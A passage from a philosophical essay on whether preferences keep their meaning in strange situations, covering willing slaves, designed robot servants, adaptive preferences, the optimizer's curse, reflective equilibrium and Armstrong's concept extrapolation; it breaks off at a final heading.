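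Specialists also find the repugnant conclusion much less decisive than they used to. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists published a joint statement saying that a theory of population isn't inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. They didn't claim that the conclusion is true, and a reader who has followed Huemer's argument may still think World 3 is worse than World 1. No survey can show that she is wrong, but she has to reject one of his steps. If she denies that World 2 is better than World 1, she must explain how a change can make things worse when everyone who already exists gains and every newcomer is glad to be alive. If she prefers World 2 to World 3, she must defend a world with less welfare and more inequality among exactly the same people. If she accepts both comparisons but still ranks World 1 above World 3, her preferences are circular, like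 those of the Las Vegas gamblers who could lose chips without playing a bet.

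## Which preferences keep their meaning

Armstrong uses the willing slaves to make the point that a strange situation weakens some preferences and leaves others as strong as before. A reader may be unable to say whether it was wrong to create the house elf, but still be quite sure that she doesn't want to be a slave herself.

The reader's wish not to be a slave keeps its meaning because the elf's existence changes nothing about her. Anyone who enslaved her would have to use force, and she would be miserable and try to escape, so in her case the usual features of slavery still go together. She may also refuse a spell that would make her glad to serve, because she cares about her present life and the spell would make her stop caring about it. This is a separate preference, since the spell would spare her the force and the misery, but she can hold it just as firmly.

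Armstrong also thinks there is no point in freeing willing slaves, but whether he is right depends on what "freeing" means. In the Harry Potter books, a wizard frees an elf by dismissing him, and a devoted elf is heartbroken. A legal right to leave would take nothing away from the elf, and it would protect him if he changed his mind or if a cruel heir inherited the house. Someone could therefore think that dismissing the elf is pointless but that giving him the legal right is important.

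### A way of sorting preferences

Armstrong's ideas about webs of connotations and meta-preferences suggest a procedure for working out which preferences still apply in a distant situation.

1. List what normally accompanies the thing the person values or objects to.
2. Ask which of these features the new situation keeps.
3. Ask which of them she cared about.
4. If that leaves the question open, consult her meta-preferences about how to extend or revise her opinions.

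Finding out which features she cared about is usually the hardest part, though ordinary life and history sometimes separate them a little. Someone who wonders whether she objects to slavery only because slaves suffer can think of a Roman secretary whose master treated him well and trusted him with money. If she still objects, suffering isn't her only reason. The secretary is easier to judge than the elf because he was a human with ordinary wants.

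She may be constructing a preference as she answers. If her answers depend on which case she considers first, her old preference probably doesn't extend to the new situation, and she should admit this rather than pick her latest answer. Her meta-preferences may help, such as a wish to rely less on disgust or to stay loyal to a tradition even where she can't defend it, but these can conflict too.

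### "Natural" food and genetic modification

Suppose a shopper prefers natural food, which she thinks of as healthy, traditional and unlikely to pollute. She has never asked which of these qualities she is paying for, and they don't always go together. American breeders produced the Lenape potato by the traditional method of crossing, released it in 1967, and withdrew it a few years later because it contained too much of a poison that potatoes naturally make. Farmers in Bangladesh can grow an aubergine that is untraditional, because it has an added gene for insect resistance, but pollutes less because it needs less insecticide.

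If the shopper cared about health, she no longer needs the word "natural" and can look at the evidence on each food. If she cared about pollution, she may have to buy the aubergine. If she cared about tradition, her preference still applies, but it now favours smoked bacon over some healthier new foods. If she cared about all three, she now has separate preferences to weigh against each other.

Opposition to genetic modification also includes several different objections, and only some of them apply to selective breeding. A person who thinks humans shouldn't alter the genes of plants at all has to reject nearly every crop. Farmers created maize, for example, from a wild grass with a few small, hard kernels by choosing which seeds to plant. A person who objects only to moving genes between unrelated species can accept maize. Someone who objects to sudden, unpredictable changes can accept slow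 breeding but should worry about some red grapefruit, because breeders produced them by exposing plants to radiation and keeping a useful mutant. Someone who dislikes companies controlling the seed supply has much the same complaint about conventional hybrids, because farmers usually have to buy the seed again every year.

There is some evidence about which version people hold. The psychologist Paul Rozin reported in 2005 that Americans thought inserting a gene from another species made an organism much less natural than domesticating it, although domestication can change far more genes. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Rozin reported that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of these opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. Many opponents therefore don't seem to be relying on a judgement about health or pollution. But people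 may tick "whatever the risks and benefits" to show how strongly they feel, without considering a case where the benefits are enormous.

Sometimes novelty is the only feature left for a preference to respond to. In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2011) suggests that people often call a technology unnatural when it is just "new enough to make us wary and uncomfortable." A preference based only on novelty will disappear as people get used to the technology. If the shopper expects hers to disappear and doesn't mind, she has little reason to limit what others may grow because of her present discomfort.

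### Inferring a value from choices

An outsider who sees only what the shopper buys can't tell which feature she cares about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, do in this position. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred options that combined a certain moral value with a certain surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose a legal assistant that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past mistakes and always works the same way. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the surface features were swapped, between an assistant that avoids harm but never adapts and one that corrects mistakes and adapts. On average, nine models chose the option with the user's value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random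 guessing, so they usually followed the surface feature. Extra examples made almost no difference, and an explicit instruction to go by the value raised the rate only to 33%.

The other 70% of the predictions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the user's past choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experiment has no human score to compare with the 30%. Human participants predicted a user's choices correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, and the value and the surface feature still went together. Even if people did well on the full test, that would show only that they are good at guessing what others care about, and the shopper herself might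 still have no preference between health and tradition.

### Petersen's defence of designed servants

Philosophers have discussed willing slaves mostly by imagining robots with minds like ours. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that we may build such robots to do work humans find unpleasant, provided we design them to want to do it. He assumes these robots would be persons with full moral standing and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he doesn't think they would be slaves, because a slave must be working against his will. He also doubts that anyone could own them, and says it would be wrong to make a robot keep washing clothes if its own reasoning had led it to stop wanting to.

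Petersen's model is the retriever, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Refusing to throw the ball does the dog no good. He asks us to imagine a retriever that becomes as intelligent as a person but still loves to fetch. Most people would find its life dull, but only because they weren't bred to enjoy it. A robot could similarly delight in clean laundry.

In his later paper, Petersen imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make any kind of person at the push of a button. He begins with a button for an ordinary baby. Further buttons produce someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, someone who loves helping people in general, and finally someone who loves doing other people's laundry. At each stage he asks what makes the new button worse than the last. If natural selection gave people such desires over hundreds of millions of years, we wouldn't say they lacked freedom or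 that their parents had wronged them. The machine could make an exact molecular copy of one of these evolved people, and Petersen thinks the copy must be as free as the original.

The small steps are less persuasive than they look, because something important can change gradually. The parents of the ordinary baby want a child at least partly for its own sake, but whoever orders the laundry worker wants clean clothes. The purpose doesn't change at any single button, so someone who compares only neighbouring buttons can easily miss the change.

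Some critics say that the launderer's life is unfulfilling and that a sculptor would have been better off. Petersen replies that the launderer could never have been the sculptor, because the other button would have produced a different person. He accepts that it may be wrong to make the launderer *instead of* the sculptor, since the world would then contain less well-being. But he asks what is wrong with pressing both buttons. He argues that if it were wrong to add a happy life whenever a better one was possible, every dolphin's birth would make the world a little worse.

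Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, answers with the case of two parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at age nine to save money. The child might prefer this to never existing, but the parents still act wrongly. So people can't justify creating someone on any terms they like merely because that person will be glad to exist. The example doesn't settle the launderer's case, though, because the launderer gets what it wants, while the child presumably wants to live.

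### Whether a designed servant is free

Mark Walker objected in 2006 that designed servants would be happy slaves. He imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose highest goal is to look after your children. As soon as someone switches it on, it hurries to your house and begs to start. Walker thinks its makers have robbed it of autonomy, which he describes as "the ability to decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing."

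Petersen points out that nobody chooses the desires they start life with. If a robot that loves sculpture can be free, so can one that loves laundry or childcare just as much. He also considers Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. Employers use their staff as a means, but they also respect the employees' own aims. A family that lets a robot do the laundry it loves does the same. This is a good reply if Walker objects to *what* the robot nanny wants, but Walker could also object that it wants so little else. A human nanny can find another family or take up painting when Jack and Jill leave home, while the Mary Poppins 3000 may have nothing left to live for.

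In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) removes most of the features that usually make servitude wrong. His imagined servants are as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work and never have to do anything immoral. They can leave whenever they like, and nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. But everything they want is connected with their service. Bales argues that their makers still impair their autonomy, which gives us a moral reason not to create them, though other reasons could outweigh it.

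Part of his argument compares servants who want whatever their masters want to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes, and sleeps with him whenever he is in the mood. She hardly governs her own life, and the servants would be even more deferential than she is, because she must have some wishes of her own. The comparison doesn't apply to a robot that loves laundry and has no interest in what its employer thinks.

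The rest of the argument also applies to the laundry robot. Bales thinks people are less autonomous if their maker gave them their desires to serve the maker's own interests. An outside cause alone doesn't make them less autonomous, since all our desires have outside causes, and he doubts that we would be less autonomous if a god had designed us. To show that the history of our values matters, he borrows a case from Alfred Mele. A dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing graduate student, until her values match those of Ann, a hard-working one. The two now think alike, but only Ann seems autonomous.

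The dean clearly wrongs Beth by destroying values she already had. Bales's servants never had other values, so Beth's case doesn't show that their history makes them less free. Petersen can agree with Bales about Beth, because he too thinks it wrong to change an existing person's desires in this way. But Petersen's molecular copies don't prove that the makers are innocent. Someone may have done wrong in making one of two equally free and happy launderers, just as a thief may have stolen one of two identical bicycles.

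### Self-respect

Someone can have a free and contented life and still undervalue himself. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) illustrates this with Douglas Adams's talking cow. The cow can converse, feel joy and take an interest in the diners, so it deserves to count as their equal, yet it will kill itself to give them a nice meal. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it fails to see what its own life is worth, and they blame its creators. They propose that anyone who designs an artificial being with human moral standing should give it an appropriate sense of its own value.

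They also imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his employer, Wooster, smile. His desires depend so completely on Wooster's that if Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Jeeves must too. If Wooster dies, Jeeves has to rebuild his desires from nothing, while Wooster could lose Jeeves and carry on much as before.

Schwitzgebel later defended the importance of self-respect with an analogy. You look into a mirror and see a train full of passengers, all of whom deserve respect. You then notice that one of them is you. It would be odd to conclude that this passenger alone doesn't matter. He admits that the argument won't convince classical utilitarians, who value self-respect only if it makes somebody happier.

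Self-respect is compatible with humble work and with sacrifice. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s, likes his job, and rides his motorcycle through the desert on weekends. He would leave if the job became unpleasant, and he wouldn't give up the motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. A soldier can respect himself and still die to save a child, but he would be making a mistake if he died to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death.

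Many people who hate slavery hate the idea that one person counts for less than another, and this idea still makes sense when the person who counts for less is happy. This seems to be the clearest objection to creating the cow and Robo-Jeeves, but it does not apply to every willing servant. A robot could love laundry the way the cleaner loves motorcycling, insist on good conditions, and regard its employer as an equal.

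### Adaptive preferences

Human beings sometimes accept servitude too, and social theorists have asked how much weight their acceptance should carry. Jon Elster discussed the question in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People form an adaptive preference when they stop wanting something because they can't have it, without realising that this is the reason. Elster suggested that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it.

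Seeing whether someone stays when free to leave is a good test for a tenant who claims to like her village but has never been allowed to leave. It works badly for the servants in Bales, who can leave at any time. Unlike the fox, who gave up his wish for the grapes, they never had a wish for freedom to give up, because their makers ensured that they wouldn't. Staying is good evidence of what people want only if nobody designed them to ignore the chance to leave.

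In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Only men there could move on to better-paid work, but Jayamma didn't complain because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum judges such preferences against a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and have some control over their surroundings, so Jayamma's acceptance doesn't excuse the kiln owners.

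The list is much less useful for an elf. Nussbaum later extended her approach to animals by asking what kind of life is characteristic of each species, but the elf's maker chose what is characteristic of elves. Petersen notes that followers of Aristotle face the same difficulty. If a creature flourishes by fulfilling its function, a robot built for laundry flourishes by doing laundry. We can use a theory of human flourishing to criticise the kiln because the owners didn't decide what human beings need.

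In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader examines preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up if she could reconsider them in better ones. Khader warns aid workers not to assume that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last, for example, may be making a sensible bargain to keep the peace at home. Khader wants aid workers to discuss the options with her instead of deciding on her behalf.

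Khader's account depends partly on a prediction about what someone would want under better conditions. We could test this on the elf by giving him wages, free time and the company of people who live differently. If he came to want another life, his old contentment would look adaptive, like Jayamma's. If he went happily back to his chores after several years, it would be hard to call his preference adaptive in Khader's sense. His return wouldn't excuse his maker, but it would be a good reason to leave the elf alone.

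### Design and upbringing

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two conscious spacecraft with the same wish. Designers build Sun Probe to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission and die there in ecstasy, and it is delighted to know this. Second Probe grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of life, and becomes a solar scientist. By the time it launches itself into the Sun, it is almost identical to Sun Probe apart from its memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more its own, because it had a long time to explore other values and could have rejected this one. They conclude that designers should give any being with a human-like ability to reflect on its values a real opportunity to do so.

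Second Probe differs from Sun Probe in two ways, since it got its wish through upbringing and also had the chance to change it. To separate these differences, suppose that every pupil at Second Probe's school ends up diving into the Sun because the teachers punish any interest in other careers. Sun Probe, meanwhile, spends a century visiting planets and talking to other scientists before it decides to launch. Sun Probe now seems to have the better claim to have chosen its death.

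Upbringing can also be worse than anything the Person-o-Matic does. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bales discusses, nurses show flowers to servant-caste babies and give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up to hate nature and spend their time usefully. A person born without any interest in flowers would be better off than these children. So it is doubtful that a wish counts for less merely because someone installed it. It counts for less if the person never had a fair chance to reconsider it, and parents, teachers and engineers can all deny someone that chance.

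Petersen agrees that his robots must be able to reject their original desires, but he thinks they might do so about as rarely as humans reason themselves out of eating or sex. It is unclear whether that is enough. If only one laundry robot in a million ever changes its mind, the makers can truthfully call the robots free and still rely on them to do the laundry. Human parents may hope for equally obedient children, but they can't choose how likely that is. The dispute between Petersen and his critics is therefore partly about how likely a servant must be to refuse before its consent means much. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that beings who might really refuse would be less useful to us, and possibly dangerous.

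### Sorting the objections to willing slavery

We can now apply the procedure to a servant like Petersen's, who loves the work and is free to leave. The first column lists common reasons for opposing slavery.

| Reason for objecting | Whether it applies to the willing servant |
|---|---|
| Slaves suffer | No, if the servant really is happy |
| Masters use force | No |
| One person owns another | No, if the law treats the servant as a free person |
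| Slaves count for less than their masters | Yes for Robo-Jeeves, but not necessarily for a robot that loves laundry |
| Someone decides what another person's life is for | Yes, unless the servant has a real chance to choose another life |

Someone who cared about equality or about who directs a person's life still has an objection to creating such a servant, though its strength depends on the details. Most people probably opposed slavery for all these reasons at once, so their objection is weaker in this case but doesn't disappear.

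Readers' meta-preferences may conflict over how seriously to take unease about robot servants. Petersen sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about his own conclusion, but he gives this feeling little weight because gut reactions to people unlike ourselves have such a bad record. A reader who wants to overcome prejudice may therefore want to ignore her unease. But Petersen also warns that intelligent people once found reasons to approve of human slavery, and that we would have strong incentives to approve of robot servants, so a reader who distrusts convenient conclusions should take her unease more seriously.

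The second consideration seems stronger here. Prejudice against outsiders has usually helped the prejudiced to keep land, jobs or power for themselves. Unease about creating servants would deprive the person who feels it of free labour, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the unease, which is also felt on the servant's behalf. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that we would probably have additional obligations to beings who owe their existence to us. If so, the fact that the servant would not otherwise exist is a poor excuse for designing it around our own convenience.

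None of this shows that we should change willing slaves who already exist. A wizard who forced a love of freedom on the elf would override the only wishes the elf has ever had. Petersen condemns people who turn someone into a servant because the new desires go against that person's will, and the same reason counts against turning a servant into someone else. It would be better to offer the elf education, wages and the right to leave, as Khader's approach suggests, and then accept his decision. Even an offer can become manipulative if the person making it keeps making it until the elf agrees.

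If elves pass on their love of service, the question of whether to create beings with that love comes up again in each generation. Someone could consistently let the present elves keep their chores and still want their children to be born with a wider range of desires. But the parents might object, and they may have a better claim than the wizards to decide how to raise their children.

### Possible marks of a robust preference

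Whether a preference keeps its meaning in a distant situation depends on whether the situation disturbs the particular things the preference presupposes. How much it presupposes is a less reliable guide. A football fan's wish for her team to win the league presupposes clubs, referees and a great many rules, yet the arrival of house elves would leave it untouched. The wish to stay alive seems to presuppose almost nothing, but a traveller whose body a machine will destroy and copy on Mars may have no idea whether using the machine would satisfy it. She had always assumed that at most one later person could have her memories, and that this person would have her body. People rarely notice such assumptions until a case violates them, so it is hard to know in advance which preferences will survive.

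When a preference has a clear object, we can more easily tell whether it has been satisfied, but we may no longer have any reason to want that object. It is usually easy to tell whether someone has a million marks, and often hard to tell whether she is leading a natural life. Yet a German who dreamed in 1913 of having a million marks could easily have got his wish ten years later, when a loaf of bread cost about 200 billion. A vaguer wish to be comfortably off would have guided him much better.

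A preference might also be more robust if several reasons support it. Suppose each of three reasons has a 20% chance of failing in some new situation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if they all depend on the same fact, the chance could be as high as 20%. Many seemingly independent reasons to oppose slavery depend on the fact that slaves don't want to be slaves. Slaves suffer, masters have to threaten them, families lose the life they had planned, and people risk death to escape. Designing a willing slave would remove all of these reasons at once. Looking for a single change that would defeat most of the reasons is therefore more informative than counting them.

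## What to do when preferences give out

A person may sort through her preferences carefully and still not know how to judge a distant situation. Armstrong calls such a situation morally underdefined, meaning that people's existing values don't determine how good or bad it is. The person can try to avoid the situation, extend her values to work out an answer, or accept that the question is open and find some way to act anyway.

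### Avoiding ambiguous situations

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong proposes a default penalty for situations where the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer go together. We should count such a situation as somewhat bad unless other considerations outweigh this. The penalty wouldn't give anyone a reason to free house elves who already exist. But someone who wants a clean house could build robots that aren't conscious instead of creating elves, and someone tempted by Douglas Adams's talking animal could grow meat in a vat.

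Armstrong would also give less weight to a person's opinions about extreme situations. She may have a firm view on how we should treat conscious plants, but it is doubtful that a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense she understands. Armstrong would discount her view however sure she is. He accepts that the default penalty may also override what she wants, at least to some extent.

In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong applies the same caution to computer copies of human minds that seem very like the original people but have lost something in the copying. Armstrong suggests avoiding a world of such copies because human flourishing may have vanished from it entirely, rather than trying to decide whether human preferences still apply to them.

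How sensible Armstrong's caution is depends on the alternative. A household that buys unconscious robots gives up almost nothing. A healthy population that replaced itself with inexact copies could lose everything, so caution seems right there. But a woman who is about to die has much less to lose, because if the copy isn't really her, she dies as she would have anyway. The same doubt about the copies is therefore a much better reason for the population to refuse than for her.

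### The optimizer's curse

A commenter under Armstrong's post replied that the penalty is "more of a theorem than an axiom", because it follows from uncertainty. Suppose we can bring about whichever of many possible situations we judge best. If we badly overestimate one, we will probably choose it and have to live in it, which is worse than missing a situation because we badly underestimated it. So we should guess low when we are unsure how good a situation is. Armstrong said he would consider this, and four years later said he agreed.

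Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85, because it is the one with the most favorable error. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it will average about 2.

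The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values of three options are one unit apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and people choose the best option 73% of the time. If the values are three units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and people choose the best option 98% of the time.

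The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the results of their decisions but doesn't mean the decisions are bad. If every estimate is equally unreliable, correcting them all usually leaves the same option at the top. The correction changes the decision when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as estimates of distant situations presumably are.

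Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what we expected before making it. For example, suppose the true values of the situations a person could bring about have an average of 5 and a standard deviation (*s*) of 3. She estimates a familiar situation at 10 and a strange one at 12, but the error in her estimates has a standard deviation (*e*) of 1 for the familiar situation and 5 for the strange one. She should give each estimate a weight of 1/(1 + (*e*/*s*)²) and the average the remaining weight.

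| Situation | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 9.5 |
| Strange | 12 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.26 × 12 + 0.74 × 5 = about 6.9 |

The strange situation looked better before the correction and looks clearly worse after it. She would have to estimate it at more than 22 for it to look better after the correction.

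Avoiding unreliable options can be a fair substitute for this calculation. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects, half of them speculative. The speculative projects were just as good on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives, though applying Smith and Winkler's correction did best.

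However, the correction moves estimates towards the average from both directions, so it isn't really a penalty. If the person had estimated the strange situation at 1, the correction would raise it to about 3.9, whereas Armstrong's penalty would lower it further. If her present situation is worth only 4, the strange one, at 6.9, is still better. Uncertainty therefore gives her a reason to stay in familiar situations only when she has a good one available.

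The result also depends on assuming that strange situations vary in value no more than familiar ones. This is hard to believe, since some distant futures might be far better or far worse than anything we know. If the true values of strange situations had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 3, her estimate of 12 would get a weight of 0.9 and the corrected value would be 11.3, so she should choose the strange situation. If strange situations were also much worse on average, she should be more cautious again. But as titotal points out, even charity evaluators struggle to estimate these averages and spreads, because they never observe the true effects of the projects they evaluate. For worlds with willing slaves, we have no sample from which to estimate them.

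The correction also assumes that an option has a true value to estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* defines the "true" expected value of an option as the one a person would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. That makes sense for an investment. For the creation of house elves, it makes sense only if unlimited reflection would lead her to a single figure, and people who think such values are undefined deny that it would. In their view, her estimate can't be off by 5, because there is no true value for it to differ from. If they are right, she may still have a reason to avoid creating the elves, but it can't be that she has probably overestimated their true value.

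### Testing caution for status quo bias

Armstrong acknowledges that the penalty adds some status quo bias to our preferences, but he thinks prudence justifies it. Philosophers usually treat status quo bias as a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of those with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

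Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce a quantity, such as human intelligence, they have to explain why the present level is about right. *Reversal test* quotes their reasoning that few levels of a quantity would be better than the levels on either side, so the actual level is unlikely to be one of them by chance. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet this challenge, for example by showing that change itself would have drawbacks. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

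We can apply the test to features of a distant situation, such as how much its inhabitants enjoy serving others, but not to moral distance itself, because no situation is closer to ours than our own. Most people would think it bad to create beings who enjoy serving others as much as house elves do, and also bad if humans enjoyed helping others much less than they do now. They might explain this by saying that our families and friendships depend on roughly the present level. That is a good reason not to change existing people, but it doesn't show that a separate community of elves would be worse than one of humans.

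If people who had always lived among elves applied the default penalty, they would count a world without willing servants as strange and therefore somewhat bad. The commenter who imagined a happier world with no idea of liberty tried this kind of reversal and concluded that some bias towards the status quo is justified, but was still puzzled because the reversal test seems to count against any such bias.

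Armstrong replied that he gives people's present values special status because he wants to work out the values of actual people. He added that this holds their values fixed but not the world, so people could still make changes that harm some of them if the overall gain is large enough. His position is consistent, but it makes the penalty a policy for people who know little about elves. The penalty isn't evidence that the elves' world is worse, and people in that world could use the same policy to avoid ours.

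People have come to accept some changes they feared at first. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, critics worried that such children would be unhealthy and that the technique would cheapen human life. More than ten million children have since been born this way, and most people now think of the technique as ordinary medicine. A modest penalty needn't have prevented its acceptance, because infertile couples wanted children very much and doctors could soon see that the babies were healthy. Armstrong says that reflection can outweigh the penalty, and gives changes in ideas about sexuality as an example. But people have also adopted some changes too quickly. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors performed tens of thousands of lobotomies, which few people would now defend.

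People's later acceptance of a change is weaker evidence when the change itself alters what they want, as the wizard's spell does. Parents who used in vitro fertilisation could at least compare the results with hopes they already had.

### Reflective equilibrium

Even someone who means to avoid strange situations has to extend her preferences a little, because she must decide how bad those situations might be. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes on a conveyor belt. When purple eggs and cubes start to arrive, the robot could ignore them, sort them by shape for a smaller reward, or put them in separate bins between the other two. Then much stranger objects appear, some alive and some glowing, and the robot can press a button to keep them away. If its goal covers only ordinary eggs and cubes, it gains nothing by pressing the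 button. But if it also loses points whenever a cube leaves the room unsorted, and it can't tell whether a glowing object counts as a cube, Armstrong thinks a cautious robot would press the button.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a general method for extending moral opinions. A person begins with judgements about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever she is less sure of when the two conflict. She continues until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, she might start by judging that chattel slavery is wrong and explain this by the principle that nobody should have unchecked power over another person. She may then notice that parents have a good deal of power over small children, and limit the principle to adults who can look after themselves.

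Rawls sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly or with little confidence. On this approach, someone who hesitates about the house elf shouldn't start from that verdict. She should settle her principles on familiar cases and then apply them to the elf. However, several principles may fit the familiar cases equally well and disagree about the elf, as the rule against unchecked power and a rule against making people miserable would. Two people could both reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree about whether to create him. She could choose the simpler principle, but she might still care about what the more complicated one protects.

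### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton suggested that a person's good depends on what a better-informed version of herself would advise. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the relevant facts about his body and circumstances would want him to want clear liquids instead. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even though he doesn't want them.

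The advantage of this account is that Lonnie's good still depends on what he is like, but he can be wrong about it. It works well in his case because the adviser needs to know only a few facts about digestion. But to advise someone on whether to become an inexact copy, or to live among willing slaves, the adviser may have to know what it is like to live those lives.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that nobody could know this about every life she might lead. For example, an adviser who remembers other ways of life can't experience an Amish life as someone who has never known the alternatives does. If the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it, and finally recovered all her memories, it would still be unclear why she should compare the lives accurately. Sobel also worries that she might see our actual lives as we see life after severe brain damage,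 and conclude that we would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person's character affects which facts she can appreciate. An adviser who could appreciate every fact would need a very different character from the person she advises, so it is unclear why that person should accept her advice. Paul's point that some experiences change what a person wants makes this difference harder to avoid, because the experiences that inform the adviser may also change what she wants.

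Railton could reply that the adviser needs only enough information for the decision at hand. That is a good defence in Lonnie's case. But a fully informed elf would probably still want to serve, because his love of service doesn't rest on a mistake. Railton's account of a person's good would then imply that the elf should be left at his chores. To decide whether anyone should have created the elf, we would need to consider everyone's interests impartially, as Railton does with moral questions. But we would then have to decide how much to count the interests of people who exist only if we create them, and learning more about elves wouldn't settle that.

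### Concept extrapolation

On AXRP, Armstrong illustrates concept extrapolation with an AI trained on pictures of people in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". If the AI later learns to change the writing, it can produce pictures of miserable people labelled "happy". Armstrong wants it to detect that the faces and labels no longer match, and to generate several possible interpretations of its original goal.

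The candidates are hard to list in advance. In another example, the AI learns to call a picture "zero" if it contains one zero above another, and "one" if it contains one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve and stroke would also tell the pictures apart, so there are hundreds of features. Armstrong says that the new pictures determine which of these are worth separating. The AI needs to distinguish top from bottom if it sees many pictures with a zero above a 1, and left from right if it sees digits cut in half.

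This method would help someone thinking about the house elf to list what she might have meant by "slavery", but she would still have to choose from the list. We can easily choose faces over labels because we already know that a written word doesn't make anyone happy. She doesn't have comparable knowledge of whether suffering or ownership makes slavery wrong. Armstrong doesn't promise that there is always a best choice. He thinks an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several, and he denies that human values have a true essence for us to discover.

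His example of a successful extension is the path from "all men are created equal" in 1776 to votes for women. He sees it as a relatively straight line, although the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend that result. The line may look straighter now than it did at the time. In 1857 the Chief Justice, Roger Taney, argued that the phrase had never included black people. Abraham Lincoln replied that it was meant to set a standard for society to approach over time. Taney may have had a better case about what some of the writers expected, but Lincoln's reading gave a reason for the equality they declared and applied it to everyone that reason covered.

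Lincoln also had to extend the Constitution to a case it didn't clearly cover. Seven states had declared secession before he took office in 1861, and the text had no provision on whether a president could stop them. His predecessor, James Buchanan, thought that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers and ordered a blockade. As Armstrong notes, both presidents could claim some support from precedent. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four, and in 1869, after a war that killed more than 600,000 people, it ruled that secession had been void. The Court's answer is now settled law, but this doesn't show that the Constitution contained it all along.

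A commenter objected that some of the extensions Armstrong needs are unsolved philosophical problems. The commenter values positive conscious experience, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having such an experience. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could turn such limited preferences into complete ones. The commenter doubted this, and thought that people extend these concepts by doing philosophy and that we would have to understand that process much better before we could teach it to a machine.

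Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't yet do this. He said the problem belongs to an earlier stage of his project, where he tries to connect the symbols in a person's head to things in the world. But the problem is no easier there. To decide whether an inexact copy of a mind is conscious, we need to know which features of human brains matter for consciousness, and in everyone we have met so far those features occur together. So someone could apply "conscious" to anything that talks like a person, or only to things with living brains, and still agree with everyone else about ordinary people.

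### Leaving the question open

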